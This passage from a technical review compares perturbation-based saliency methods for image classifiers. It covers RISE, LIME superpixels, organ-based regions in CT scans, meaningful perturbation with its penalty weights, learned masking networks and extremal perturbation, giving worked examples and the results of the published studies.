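where $\bar f$ is the average score over all masks and $K(\lambda, j)$ is the covariance of the mask values at the two pixels, divided by $p(1-p)$. Along a row, $K$ drops to half its peak at a distance of about 26 pixels and reaches zero at about 73. RISE therefore blurs the contributions roughly as much as a sliding patch of 53 pixels would, although its maps show no squares. A pixel with no influence scores $\bar f$ and not 0, so only differences within a RISE map carry information.

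Anatomical regions are outlined using outside knowledge. In a medical scan, a separate program labels the organs, and each organ becomes one region. This suits a network that processes each organ as a unit, but nobody can confirm in advance that a network does so.

### Support and counter-evidence in one region

Suppose a river 8 pixels wide runs straight across a square 32 pixels on a side, so the square contains 256 pixels of water and 768 of bank. Suppose also that the model is additive, and that hiding the water lowers the class score by 6 while hiding the banks raises it by 4. Hiding the whole square then lowers the score by 2. If the map assigns a value of 2 to every pixel in the square, it shows the banks as mild support for the class, even though they count against it. Separate regions for water and land would get values of 6 and −4.

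However, a 1,024-pixel region that contains only this river must extend 128 pixels along it, so its single score can't show which stretch of water mattered. SLIC's distance penalty discourages such long shapes, and at high compactness the region will again include some of the bank.

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, call regions that contain both classes mixed patches. They studied them in flood detection, using satellite radar images of 512 by 512 pixels from a set of about 450 that people had labelled by hand, covering eleven floods. Their model is a U-Net, a convolutional network that gives every pixel its own probability of being water. Since there is no single class score to track, they measured how far hiding a region lowers the water probability elsewhere:

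$$r_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{q \in A \setminus P_i}\big[\,y_q(x) - y_q(\hat x_i)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the area the user wants explained (normally all the predicted water), $P_i$ is the perturbed region, $\hat x_i$ is the altered image, $y_q$ is the water probability at pixel $q$, and $N_i$ is the number of pixels of $A$ outside $P_i$. Leaving out the perturbed pixels avoids a bias, because the probabilities change most there. A large window therefore leaves less area over which to measure the effect. If a window covers a whole pond, its score reflects only the effect on water elsewhere.

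Schlegel and Hänsch compared windows of 8, 32 and 128 pixels, either side by side or overlapping by half their width, and SLIC superpixels of matching size. They filled every region with the mean value of background pixels, which showed the differences between geometries most clearly.

Smaller regions had lower relevance scores, while squares and superpixels of similar size had scores in the same range. A 128-pixel window covers a sixteenth of the image, 256 times the area of an 8-pixel window, so it disturbs the prediction far more. A cut-off for "important" chosen at one size is therefore meaningless at another, though it might still work for a different shape of similar size.

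The size and shape of a patch both affected how it mixed the two classes. A narrow river branch received a different relevance under a large square than under a superpixel that followed its course. The effect was clearest in scenes almost covered by water and in scenes with only tiny spots of it. When a patch contained both classes, Schlegel and Hänsch could not recover what each part had contributed.

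Large windows produced coarse, fragmented maps, especially when they lay side by side and cut across shorelines. Overlapping the windows reduced this problem. Small windows separated water from land better, and superpixels followed the structures in the image best.

The finer maps take longer to compute, especially with random fillers, which require repeated sampling. The number of separate windows grows with $1/w^2$ as the width $w$ falls, and halving the stride multiplies the runs by about four:

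| Window width | Runs, side by side | Runs, half overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 16 | 49 |
| 32 pixels | 256 | 961 |
| 8 pixels | 4,096 | 16,129 |

These counts assume that every window lies wholly inside the image. For superpixels, the run time depends on how many there are.

Schlegel and Hänsch reached these conclusions about geometry by inspecting maps, and show two example images from each of five groups of scenes. Their deletion test compared five replacement values using only 32-pixel windows, so it doesn't measure whether squares or superpixels describe the network more faithfully. The preference for superpixels especially needs that comparison, because a superpixel map follows the outlines in the picture by construction, even if the network ignores them.

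Bansal and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect when they reran LIME with different random seeds and the same settings. Structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across the four classifiers, so the scores had changed considerably. A second measure, which compares the directions of edges in the maps, remained high. Bansal and colleagues explain that SLIC imposes a strong structure on every map. The outlines stay the same while the scores inside them change, so a viewer may think the explanation is stable when only the outlines are.

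A filler can also have a different effect in mixed regions. One of Schlegel and Hänsch's fillers shuffles the pixels within each window. In open water or on plain land, shuffling leaves the evidence for the class largely intact, but in a window that contains a shoreline or a thin river, it scrambles water and land together. The resulting maps highlighted shorelines everywhere, and whole rivers where the river was narrower than the window. In scenes with little water, deleting regions in the order of these maps quickly ruined the prediction, which is normally a sign of a good map. Schlegel and Hänsch warn that this agreement between the maps and the deletion test may be coincidental. The network may have reacted to the broken boundary, in which case the water looked decisive only because it was narrow enough to fit inside a window.

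### Whether following the picture helps

Petsiuk and colleagues argued that LIME had weaker results than RISE because its superpixels may not capture the correct regions. But the two methods also differ in how they calculate scores and in whether their masks have soft edges.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, split such methods into their components and tested over 300 combinations of them. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which they ran close to a billion times in total. They divided each image into regions with either a fixed 7 by 7 grid or SLIC with 49 centres. They softened the edges of both kinds of region with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each mask value with a weighted average of nearby values. At the filter width they chose, a mask still acts at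 about 16% of full strength 10 pixels outside a long straight edge.

They also drew two maps from each set of region scores. One gives every pixel the score of its region. The other gives pixel $q$ an average over all regions,

$$w_q = \frac{\sum_s M_s^q\,w_s}{\sum_s M_s^q},$$

where $w_s$ is the score of region $s$ and $M_s^q$ is how strongly that region's soft mask altered the pixel. A pixel on the border between regions scoring 0.6 and 0.2, altered equally by both, receives 0.4.

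The table gives the average symmetric relevance gain (SRG), multiplied by 100, for the versions with Gaussian edges. A higher value is better.

| How the region scores are calculated | Grid, one score per region | Grid, score per pixel | SLIC, one score per region | SLIC, score per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop when the region is hidden (PDA) | 14.9 | 16.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| Linear fit (LIME) | 15.0 | 16.8 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
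| Linear fit weighted towards Shapley values (SHAP) | 14.6 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| Average score when the region is visible (RISE) | 15.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Contextual importance and utility (CIU) | 11.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 16.8 |

CIU's values are low partly because its row covers only tests that hide or keep one region at a time. RISE softens the grid by enlarging it, which gave results within 0.3 points of those from the Gaussian filter.

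SLIC beat the grid in all ten comparisons, so superpixels themselves are unlikely to explain LIME's weaker scores in the experiments by Petsiuk and colleagues. In the unsmoothed maps, which have one score per region, SLIC's advantage was 2.2 to 4.1 points. In the smoothed maps, which have a score per pixel, it fell to 1.0 to 1.6 points for every calculation except CIU. Those four calculations differ from one another by up to 1.3 points on the same regions. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that segmentation matters more than the formula for the scores, which is clear for the unsmoothed maps but much less so for the smoothed ones.

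The number of regions hidden together mattered more than their shape. Hiding one region at a time gave an average SRG of 13.3, while several thousand random combinations gave 25.6 with the RISE calculation. This is consistent with the interactions in the previous section, since hiding one region reveals little about evidence that other regions duplicate. The total number of regions also determines how many runs a method needs. With 50 random combinations, LIME's linear fit had to estimate 49 weights and a constant from 50 results, and it scored only 6.8. With 400 combinations, it scored 24.1.

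Because the grid and SLIC had the same number of regions, the experiment tests shape and smoothing but not size. Seven cells per side may be a poor choice for both. Pihlgren and Främling also left out the random offset that RISE gives each mask, because the other calculations can't use it. So the table doesn't show that SLIC beats the original RISE.

Some of the benefit of smoothing may come from how SRG works. The test here removes about 5,600 pixels at each step, or roughly five and a half regions. When all the pixels in a region have the same score, the program breaks ties arbitrarily, so most steps remove an arbitrary piece of some region. A per-pixel map has few ties and avoids this.

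Bansal and colleagues varied the number of superpixels, the regions LIME perturbs, and found that this changed LIME's insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing its random seed did. To measure each change, they averaged the score over the 1,735 photographs at each setting and took the standard deviation of those averages. They repeated this for each of the four classifiers.

The ratio is so large partly because the seed hardly affects an average. A new seed changed the insertion score on a single image by about 0.04, but the score rises for some images and falls for others, so the changes nearly cancel over the dataset. Changing the number of superpixels does shift the average. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much more a single map changes, and Bansal and colleagues do not list in their text the numbers of superpixels they compared. It does show that a comparison between LIME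 and another method can depend on this setting even over a large set of images. Some methods combine segmentations of several sizes instead of choosing one.

### Organs as regions

In medical scans, the person reading the map often thinks in organs, and a score for "the liver" is easier to use than a score for a cube of tissue that includes parts of three organs. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, compared three ways of dividing whole-body CT scans into regions. Their network outlines the lymph nodes and the spleen for planning radiotherapy. They hid regions by giving them the density of air and estimated Shapley values, using three kinds of region:

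- whole organs as labelled by TotalSegmentator, a separate segmentation program, which gave about nine regions
- regular blocks of roughly equal physical size that ignore the anatomy
- hybrid regions, made by cutting the regular blocks along organ boundaries

The regular and hybrid divisions typically had several hundred regions, so comparing either with whole organs changes the number of regions as well as their shape. Comparing the regular and hybrid divisions with each other comes closer to testing shape alone.

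Brioso and colleagues scored the maps by the gap between two removal curves, as in SRG, but rescaled the curves for each scan. When they measured the damage by the overlap between the new and original outlines, regular blocks scored 0.84, hybrid regions 0.70 and whole organs 0.59.

Brioso and colleagues argue that these numbers unfairly favour the blocks that ignore anatomy. Regular blocks can cover the tissue that the network is supposed to outline, and hiding that tissue destroys the outline. Such a block gets a high score, but the score doesn't show a doctor which surroundings influenced the network. The blocks also cover more of the scan, because the other two divisions leave out everything that carries no organ label. Schlegel and Hänsch's formula deals with part of this problem by not measuring the effect inside the perturbed region.

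The ranking changed when the score tracked false positives, meaning tissue that the network wrongly includes. Hybrid regions then scored 0.67, whole organs 0.53 and regular blocks 0.48. The maps suggest that whole organs did worse than hybrids because different parts of one organ sometimes had opposite effects on the false positives. A region that follows an organ's outline perfectly excludes other organs but can still combine these opposing effects.

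Shape also affected the running time. The network processes a scan in overlapping windows, and the program reuses stored results for any window that a test leaves unchanged. It could reuse results for 32% of windows with whole organs and 30% with hybrid regions, but only 15% with regular blocks. At 2,000 tests per scan, hybrid regions took about two hours and regular blocks about two and a half.

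All these results come from eight scans, and Brioso and colleagues call the trends preliminary. No clinicians judged the maps, so the claim that organ-based regions are easier to interpret is plausible but untested.

### Outlines that give the object away

Another drawback of a region that fits an object closely is that painting it a flat colour leaves the object's silhouette visible. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules for choosing the flat colour in LIME on a photograph of a band-aid, and found that none made LIME rank the band-aid's own superpixel as the most important. They explain that LIME can miss an important superpixel because the new colour may resemble the old one, or because the shape of the region may reveal what was there.

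Filling the region with realistic content should remove the silhouette, but a region that fits the object closely then causes a different problem. LIME's default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, tends to leave thin slivers of an object just outside the superpixel. LaMa, the inpainting model that Lindl and colleagues used, can rebuild the object from these slivers. In a picture of three rose hips, it painted them back in. The test then hides almost nothing, so the region appears unimportant even if the classifier relies on it.

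To solve this, they widen each superpixel before filling it. The program traces the superpixel's outline and adds every pixel within a small square that extends $m$ pixels out from each point on the outline. When a test hides several superpixels, it hides all their widened versions together. With $m = 8$, the inpainting model replaced the rose hips with background.

Widening a superpixel also increases its area. A square superpixel 32 pixels wide grows to 38 pixels wide and 1.4 times its area at $m = 3$, and to 48 pixels wide and 2.25 times its area at $m = 8$. The added border belongs to the neighbours, so part of their evidence also counts towards this superpixel. Lindl and colleagues found that their method ranked superpixels slightly less consistently than ordinary LIME when they repeated it with new random samples. They suggest that this is partly because of the overlap and partly because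 the content painted into a region depends on which other regions are missing.

They tested widths of 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels on 100 ImageNet photographs. Their score takes the smallest rectangle that contains the most important superpixels, enlarges it to full size and runs the classifier on it:

$$s = \log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log f,$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $f$ is the class probability for the crop. A lower value is better. The averages were −1.77 without widening, −1.82 at 3 pixels, −1.73 at 5 and −1.69 at 8, compared with −1.63 for ordinary LIME.

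Widening by 3 pixels improved the score by as much as a crop about 5% smaller would at the same probability. The scores of individual images varied far more, with the middle half spread over more than a full point. The score also reduces every map to a rectangle. Most of the gain over ordinary LIME came from the inpainting model. When Lindl and colleagues repeated the test with an older inpainting model, DeepFill, the best average came at 8 pixels instead of 3. A few pixels of border can decide a single test, as with the rose hips, but these averages are too close together to recommend a width.

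## Learned masks with a penalty on size

Meaningful perturbation uses the network's response to shape the region, unlike sliding patches, superpixels and random grids, which fix their regions without regard to it. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) adjust the mask's values by gradient descent until hiding a small part of the picture sharply lowers the class score. For a photograph of a Pekinese, the resulting mask covered the dog's face. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", it covered a spoon, not the jar. The user doesn't draw the region, but several settings still determine how large it can be.

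### Why a free mask fools the network

As before, $m(u)=1$ keeps pixel $u$ and $m(u)=0$ hides it. Let $\Phi(x;m)$ be the altered image and $f$ the probability of the class. The simplest form of the deletion task is

$$\min_m\; f\big(\Phi(x;m)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1-m(u)\big).$$

The first term is the probability that remains after masking, and the second penalizes the hidden area, counting a half-hidden pixel as half. At each step, the program computes how the probability would change if each mask value changed slightly, so unlike the sliding-patch method, it needs the network's gradients.

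Used alone, this objective tends to find patterns that fool the network. A full-size mask for a 224-pixel image has 50,176 adjustable values, and the size term penalizes only their total. Lowering every value by 0.01 therefore adds the same penalty as hiding about 500 pixels completely. If each of these tiny changes lowers the probability, together they can lower it more than hiding the object would. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows such a mask on a photograph of a tabby cat. The picture looks almost unchanged, but the classifier no longer recognises the cat.

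A mask can also add edges to the image where it alternates between keeping and hiding, and a flat or noisy replacement value makes these edges sharp. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, which used a constant colour as the replacement, the mask put sharp artefacts in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. The second example used their published default weights for size and smoothness, so the penalties alone did not prevent the problem.

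### The full objective and its defaults

Fong and Vedaldi made such patterns harder to form by penalising rough masks, learning the mask on a coarse grid, and shifting the image at random:

$$\min_m\; \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f\big(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);M)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is again the penalty on size, summed over the cells of the coarse grid. The second, called total variation, raises the difference between each cell and its neighbours to the power $\beta$ and sums the results. The third is the probability averaged over small random shifts $\tau$, where $M$ is the mask enlarged to the size of the image. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels loses its effect when the image shifts.

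Fong and Vedaldi used these settings for GoogLeNet:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Size weight $\lambda_1$ | 0.0001 |
| Smoothness weight $\lambda_2$ | 0.01 |
| Smoothness exponent $\beta$ | 3 |
| Mask grid | 28 by 28 cells, enlarged 8 times |
| Blur applied to the enlarged mask | standard deviation 5 pixels |
| Strongest blur applied to the image | standard deviation 10 pixels |
| Random shift | 0 to 3 pixels |
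| Optimisation | 300 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.1 |

The method blurs a pixel more strongly the lower its mask value. The formula printed in 2017 reverses this, putting the strongest blur where $m=1$. The optimisation starts from a blurred disc in the centre of the image, the smallest one that achieves 99% of the drop in the class score produced by blurring the whole image. Each step enlarges the mask to the size of the image, shifts and blurs the image, runs the network, and adjusts the 784 mask values to lower the total loss.

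### How the settings determine the size

The size weight works like a price. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. Hiding the dog's face takes 20 cells and lowers the probability to 0.10, while hiding the whole dog takes 120 cells and lowers it to 0.05. Ignoring smoothness, the total costs are:

| Size weight | Hide nothing | Hide the face | Hide the whole dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.900 | 0.102 | **0.062** |
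| 0.001 | 0.900 | **0.120** | 0.170 |
| 0.05 | **0.900** | 1.100 | 6.050 |

The preferred mask changes at a weight of 0.0005, where the penalty on the extra 100 cells equals the extra 0.05 of probability. Fong and Vedaldi used both 0.0001 and 0.001, for different purposes. With one weight the explanation would be that the network relies on the dog, and with the other that it relies on the face, although the network's responses are the same.

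Trying many weights may not produce masks of intermediate size. Suppose a third mask hides the head and chest, 70 cells, and lowers the probability to 0.09. It is better than the face mask only if the weight is below 0.0002 and better than the whole-dog mask only if the weight is above 0.0008, so it is never the best of the three. As the weight rises, the size of the best mask changes directly from 120 cells to 20.

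At the default weights, the smoothness penalty can restrict the region more than the size penalty does. Fully hiding a block of 5 by 5 cells adds a size penalty of 0.0025. If the block has hard edges, each of its 20 exposed cell sides adds a smoothness penalty of 0.01, for a total of 0.20. Fading an edge over four equal steps reduces its penalty to a sixteenth, because $4 \times 0.25^3 = 0.0625$, so the optimisation favours soft borders that spread beyond the evidence. With $\beta = 2$, the same fade reduces the penalty only to a quarter, so hard edges are penalised less relative to soft ones.

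The smoothness penalty also favours one compact region over several small ones. Four hidden cells in a square block have 8 exposed sides, whereas four isolated cells have 16. A mask may therefore join two nearby cues and cover the background between them. Small regions also have more edge relative to their area. This is consistent with Fong and Vedaldi's observation that the method often produced no useful map for very small objects, which they attribute to the size and smoothness penalties.

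The grid limits how small the region can be. One cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, but the blur applied after enlargement spreads it out, so a single fully hidden cell reaches only about 30% of full strength at its centre. A block of three by three cells, 24 pixels wide, reaches about 95%. Anything narrower, such as the 19-pixel tennis ball in the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, can't be hidden completely without also disturbing its surroundings. The grid is kept coarse because a finer one would give the optimisation more freedom to build adversarial patterns.

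*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), which optimises a gradual sequence of masks, found that adversarial masks disappeared once the smoothing filter reached 5 pixels, and that accuracy in the pointing game peaked at 7 pixels. With unmodified masks, however, accuracy in one example fell steadily as smoothing increased, because the highest point of the map tended to move to the edge of the image. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) found that smoothness penalties and coarse grids made masks look better but lowered their completeness, a measure of how well the kept part alone supports the prediction.

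The blur determines which details a mask can remove. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2)$. At the default $\sigma$ of 10 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every 50 pixels keep 45%, and those that repeat every 100 keep 82%. Fur and lettering vanish, while the broad shapes of a landscape remain. Dabkowski and Gal note that blur removes evidence poorly from pictures such as seashores and mountains. Even a mask that covers such a picture entirely may leave the class recognisable, because of the blur rather than the size of the region.

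### Quantities without a common unit

The objective adds together a probability, the number of hidden cells and a measure of roughness. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that these quantities are "not commensurate", so different weights produce different masks with no clear way to compare them.

A published weight means little without the score and the grid it was meant for, as the dog example shows. If the user minimises the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, instead of the probability $p$, masking the whole dog lowers the score by 0.75 more than masking the face, instead of 0.05 more. The weight at which the best mask switches from the whole dog to the face rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0075, so a weight of 0.001 now selects the whole dog. If the user instead keeps the probability but doubles the grid to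 56 by 56, the same regions contain four times as many cells and the switch happens at 0.000125.

The effect of a given penalty weight also depends on the network's confidence in the image's class. At a weight of 0.001, lowering the class probability from 0.90 could justify hiding all 784 cells, but lowering it from 0.05 could justify hiding at most 50. A user who compares the two masks could mistake the network's low confidence for reliance on a small detail.

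Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, list the weights they used when they masked the internal layers of VGG-16, where the mask has the same grid as the layer. The last column multiplies the size weight by the number of cells, which gives the charge for hiding everything:

| Mask grid | Size weight | Smoothness weight | Charge for hiding everything |
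|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 56 × 56 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 13 × 13 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.49 |

They conclude that smaller grids need a stronger size penalty and a weaker smoothness penalty. The weight on size rises partly because a smaller grid has fewer cells to add up. But the penalty for hiding the same fraction of a layer still varies more than tenfold, without steadily rising or falling, which suggests that they tuned the weights separately for each layer.

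Tuning also affected Fong and Vedaldi's comparison with other methods. For locating objects, they raised the size weight to 0.001, lowered $\beta$ to 2, and suppressed the five most probable classes together to cover more of the object. With one way of turning maps into boxes, this reduced the error from 46.0% to 43.2%. Grad-CAM's error was 47.5%, so their lead over Grad-CAM grew from 1.5 to 4.3 points. They changed the weights and the target together, so how much each contributed is unclear from these results.

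Fong and Vedaldi also played the pointing game on about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with many small objects. The learned mask, whose size is optimised, hit the object 37.5% of the time, while an ordinary sliding square with a fixed width of 35 pixels hit it 44.5% of the time. They had not expected a strong result, because a minimal mask may cover only part of the object or something that merely accompanies it.

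*Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries* (2018) uses the same objective with very different weights, 0.01 for size and 0.0001 for smoothness, on a mask as large as the image. The formula writes the size term as a sum over pixels. With a plain sum, the penalty for hiding more than 100 pixels would exceed the largest possible drop in probability, so the program probably used an average. Copying such a weight into other software could therefore produce a much larger or smaller region.

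Newer methods still require a choice of penalty weights. *SSplain* (2025), a method for explaining diagnoses of eye disease in premature babies, limits the mask's size with a constraint but keeps an adjustable weight for smoothness. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a masking network with five equally weighted losses, including one for size and one for smoothness. When losses have different scales, equal weights give some more influence than others. Fong and colleagues instead fixed the mask's area in advance.

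### Blur radius, stopping time and random starts

Bansal and colleagues measured how much three other settings matter, using the same photographs and classifiers as in their patch experiments. They compared the default blur radius of 10 with radii of 5 and 30, and the default 300 steps with 10, 150 and 450. They also replaced the starting disc with random masks and tried five random seeds. They object to the disc because it suits ImageNet, where the object is usually in the middle, and steers the result towards centred objects.

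Changing the blur radius made the average insertion score over the dataset vary 16.6 times as much as changing the seed did, and changing the number of steps made it vary 74 times as much. As with LIME, these ratios understate how much the seed matters for a single map. The structural similarity between maps from different seeds was only 0.74 for the standard GoogLeNet and 0.72 for the standard ResNet-50, compared with about 0.95 for the robust versions.

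The range of steps was also very wide. It included ten steps, a thirtieth of the default, so part of the factor of 74 probably comes from stopping long before the mask has settled. But running longer didn't guarantee a settled mask. In a picture of a studio couch, the standard ResNet-50's mask looked stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at 289, 309, 319 and 449. The robust ResNet-50 reached its final mask after about ten steps. If a user stops both after 300 steps and finds one map noisy, the difference may come from the optimisation rather than the evidence the networks use.

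A larger blur radius made the maps sparser and noisier for the standard ResNet-50, but smoother and more concentrated for the robust one. Bansal and colleagues don't explain why. A strong blur changes each pixel more for the same mask value, so masking scattered pixels may be enough to fool a standard network, while a robust network may respond only when a whole region disappears. The radius that gives compact maps therefore depends on the network, and how alike two networks appear could depend on the radius at which they are compared.

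### A network that draws the masks

Dabkowski and Gal argue that a mask optimised for one image overfits that image. A strong smoothness penalty is then needed to prevent adversarial patterns, and this makes the mask blurry. They trained a second network to draw masks, so that it learns about the size and shape of regions from a whole dataset. The trained network takes an image and a class and produces a mask in one pass, at more than 100 images per second.

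A single mask has to pass both a preservation test and a deletion test, although the smallest regions that pass each can differ greatly in size. In a photograph of seals, part of one seal's face, with whiskers, was enough to make the classifier more than 90% confident. Preventing a confident classification required deleting a much larger region, which removed all evidence of seals.

In their notation, the mask $M$ is 1 inside the important region. The training objective is

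$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(M)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{AV}(M)-\log f\big(\Phi(X,M)\big)+\lambda_3\,f\big(\Phi(X,1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4},$$

where TV is the roughness and AV the average mask value. The third term is small when the region alone supports the class, and the fourth when the rest of the picture does not. The published weights are 10, 0.001 and 5, with an exponent of 0.3. The exponent keeps up the pressure when the probability is already low: reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the fourth term from 1.26 to 0.63.

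With the weights as printed, selecting the entire image adds a penalty of only 0.001. A mask of the whole image is also perfectly smooth, supports the class, and leaves nothing outside it, so it would usually be close to the best possible mask. The published masks fit objects closely, so probably either the software scaled the terms differently or the weights were printed in the wrong order. Either way, a network trained on many images still depends on a size weight chosen by hand.

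Training required 250,000 labelled ImageNet images and access to the classifier's gradients, and Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masking network for each of three classifiers. They also needed two precautions:

- In 30% of cases they supplied a class that was not in the picture and penalised any mask at all. Without this, the network ignored the requested class and always masked the main object.
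- They changed the replacement image at random, using a strong blur half of the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that the network could not adapt to one filler.

For GoogLeNet, the masking network's localisation error was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for masks optimised image by image and 46.3% for a fixed central box covering half the image. The masks for AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, were somewhat larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet requires more evidence, which would mean that the masking network had learned something about how much evidence each classifier requires.

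Good localisation is weaker evidence that the masking network had learned which regions the classifier relies on. The network's encoder had been trained to classify ImageNet images, so it could have learned to outline the requested object regardless of what the classifier used. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their model may have biases of its own. They also trained a version from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images, and its masks still showed recognisable objects. A pretrained encoder cannot explain those outlines, but the masks may still follow objects more closely than the evidence the classifier uses. Sarpong and Commey list the need to verify this additional model as the trade-off for its speed.

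Their crop-based score, which Lindl and colleagues later used to compare widened superpixels, also favours some region sizes, since it does not improve when a region shrinks below 5% of the image. If most training images show one large object in the centre, the network learns region sizes from such images, and these experiments do not show that those sizes suit a photograph of distant birds or a medical scan.

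*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a similar explainer for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but targets deletion and insertion curves. During training, it averages the heatmap over the cells of a square grid, ranks the cells, and perturbs the image in that order over 16 steps. Ranking removes the need to choose one final mask size, but the number of cells still determines how much of the image changes together.

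## Learned masks with a fixed area

In extremal perturbation, Fong and colleagues replaced the penalty on mask size with a fixed area. The user chooses what fraction of the image the mask must cover, and the optimisation searches for the best mask of that size. In the earlier dog example, no weight on mask size selected the mask covering the head and chest. When the area is fixed at 70 of the 784 cells, about 9% of the image, that mask is the best choice.

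### From a chosen area to the smallest sufficient one

The method normally runs as a preservation test. Let $m \otimes x$ be a copy of the picture that is sharp where $m=1$ and has the strongest blur where $m=0$. For an area $a$, written as a fraction of the image, the search is for

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m)=a}{\arg\max}\ f(m \otimes x),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks and $f$ is the raw class score. The program repeats the search for several areas and takes the smallest one whose mask reaches a target score $f_0$:

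$$a^* = \min\{a : f(m_a \otimes x) \ge f_0\}.$$

Fong and colleagues set the target to the score of the unaltered picture. The mask at $a^*$ is the extremal mask.

Suppose a picture is divided into ten tiles whose contributions to the score are additive, with values 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −2, and smoothness is ignored. The whole picture scores 6 and a fully blurred copy scores 0. The best single tile scores 5 and the best pair scores 8, so $a^*$ is 20%. The best three tiles score 9, more than the whole picture, because they leave out the two tiles with negative contributions.

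The tile worth 1 supports the class but lies outside the extremal mask. If the two negative tiles contributed nothing, the whole picture would score 9 and $a^*$ would rise to 30%, even though the supporting evidence would be the same. A small $a^*$ can therefore mean that the support is concentrated, or that evidence against the class elsewhere in the picture has lowered the target.

The search also has a deletion version, which minimises the score of the area outside the mask, and a combined version, which maximises the difference between the scores inside and outside the mask. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* lets the user choose any of the three.

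### Sorting the mask to fix its area

Gradient descent needs mask values that can vary continuously between 0 and 1, which makes "area" ambiguous. Counting the pixels close to 1 would require a rule for what counts as close. Fong and colleagues instead sort all the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with the sorted values of a perfect mask:

$$R_a(m) = \lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2.$$

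The vector $r_a$ contains zeros for the first $1-a$ of its entries and ones for the rest. For ten pixels and $a = 0.3$, the comparison looks like this:

| | Sorted values | Sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Two undecided pixels | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Every pixel at 0.3 | 0.3 ten times | 3 | 2.1 |
| One pixel too many | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |

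The first three masks have the same total, so the size penalty of meaningful perturbation would be the same for all three, but the sorted loss differs between them. In the second row, the sorted loss pushes one of the pixels at 0.5 down to 0 and the other up to 1. Their order in the sort determines which one goes up, so if the network's gradient has raised one pixel slightly above the other, the loss pushes the higher one to 1.

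The program maximises $f(m \otimes x) - \lambda R_a(m)$, which reintroduces a weight, $\lambda$. Fong and colleagues argue that its value hardly matters, because they make it as large as is numerically possible and expect the mask to match the target area almost exactly. They start with a mask that keeps every pixel and with $\lambda = 300$, then double $\lambda$ one third and two thirds of the way through 1,600 steps.

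### Smoothing that leaves full-strength values

A smooth mask excludes the scattered patterns that fool networks, but ordinary smoothing conflicts with the area loss. Suppose a smoothing kernel has the value 1 at its centre, 0.5 one pixel away and 0 beyond. Averaging a row that contains a single 1 gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, so no pixel remains fully kept. Max-convolution takes the largest weighted value instead of the average:

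$$m(u) = \max_v\ k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

Here $\bar m$ is a coarse mask that the program adjusts, and $k$ is the kernel. The same row becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5. Fong and colleagues prove that a value of 1 in $\bar m$ stays 1 in $m$, and that $m$ never changes more steeply than the kernel does. The formula printed for their kernel grows with distance, but they describe a disc that is flat in the middle and then fades, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign.

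A true maximum passes its gradient to a single cell, which slows learning. The program therefore uses a soft maximum, an average that weights each value $v$ by $\exp(v/T)$, with $1/T$ about 20. For the values 1.0 and 0.9, it returns 0.988 and passes some gradient to both cells.

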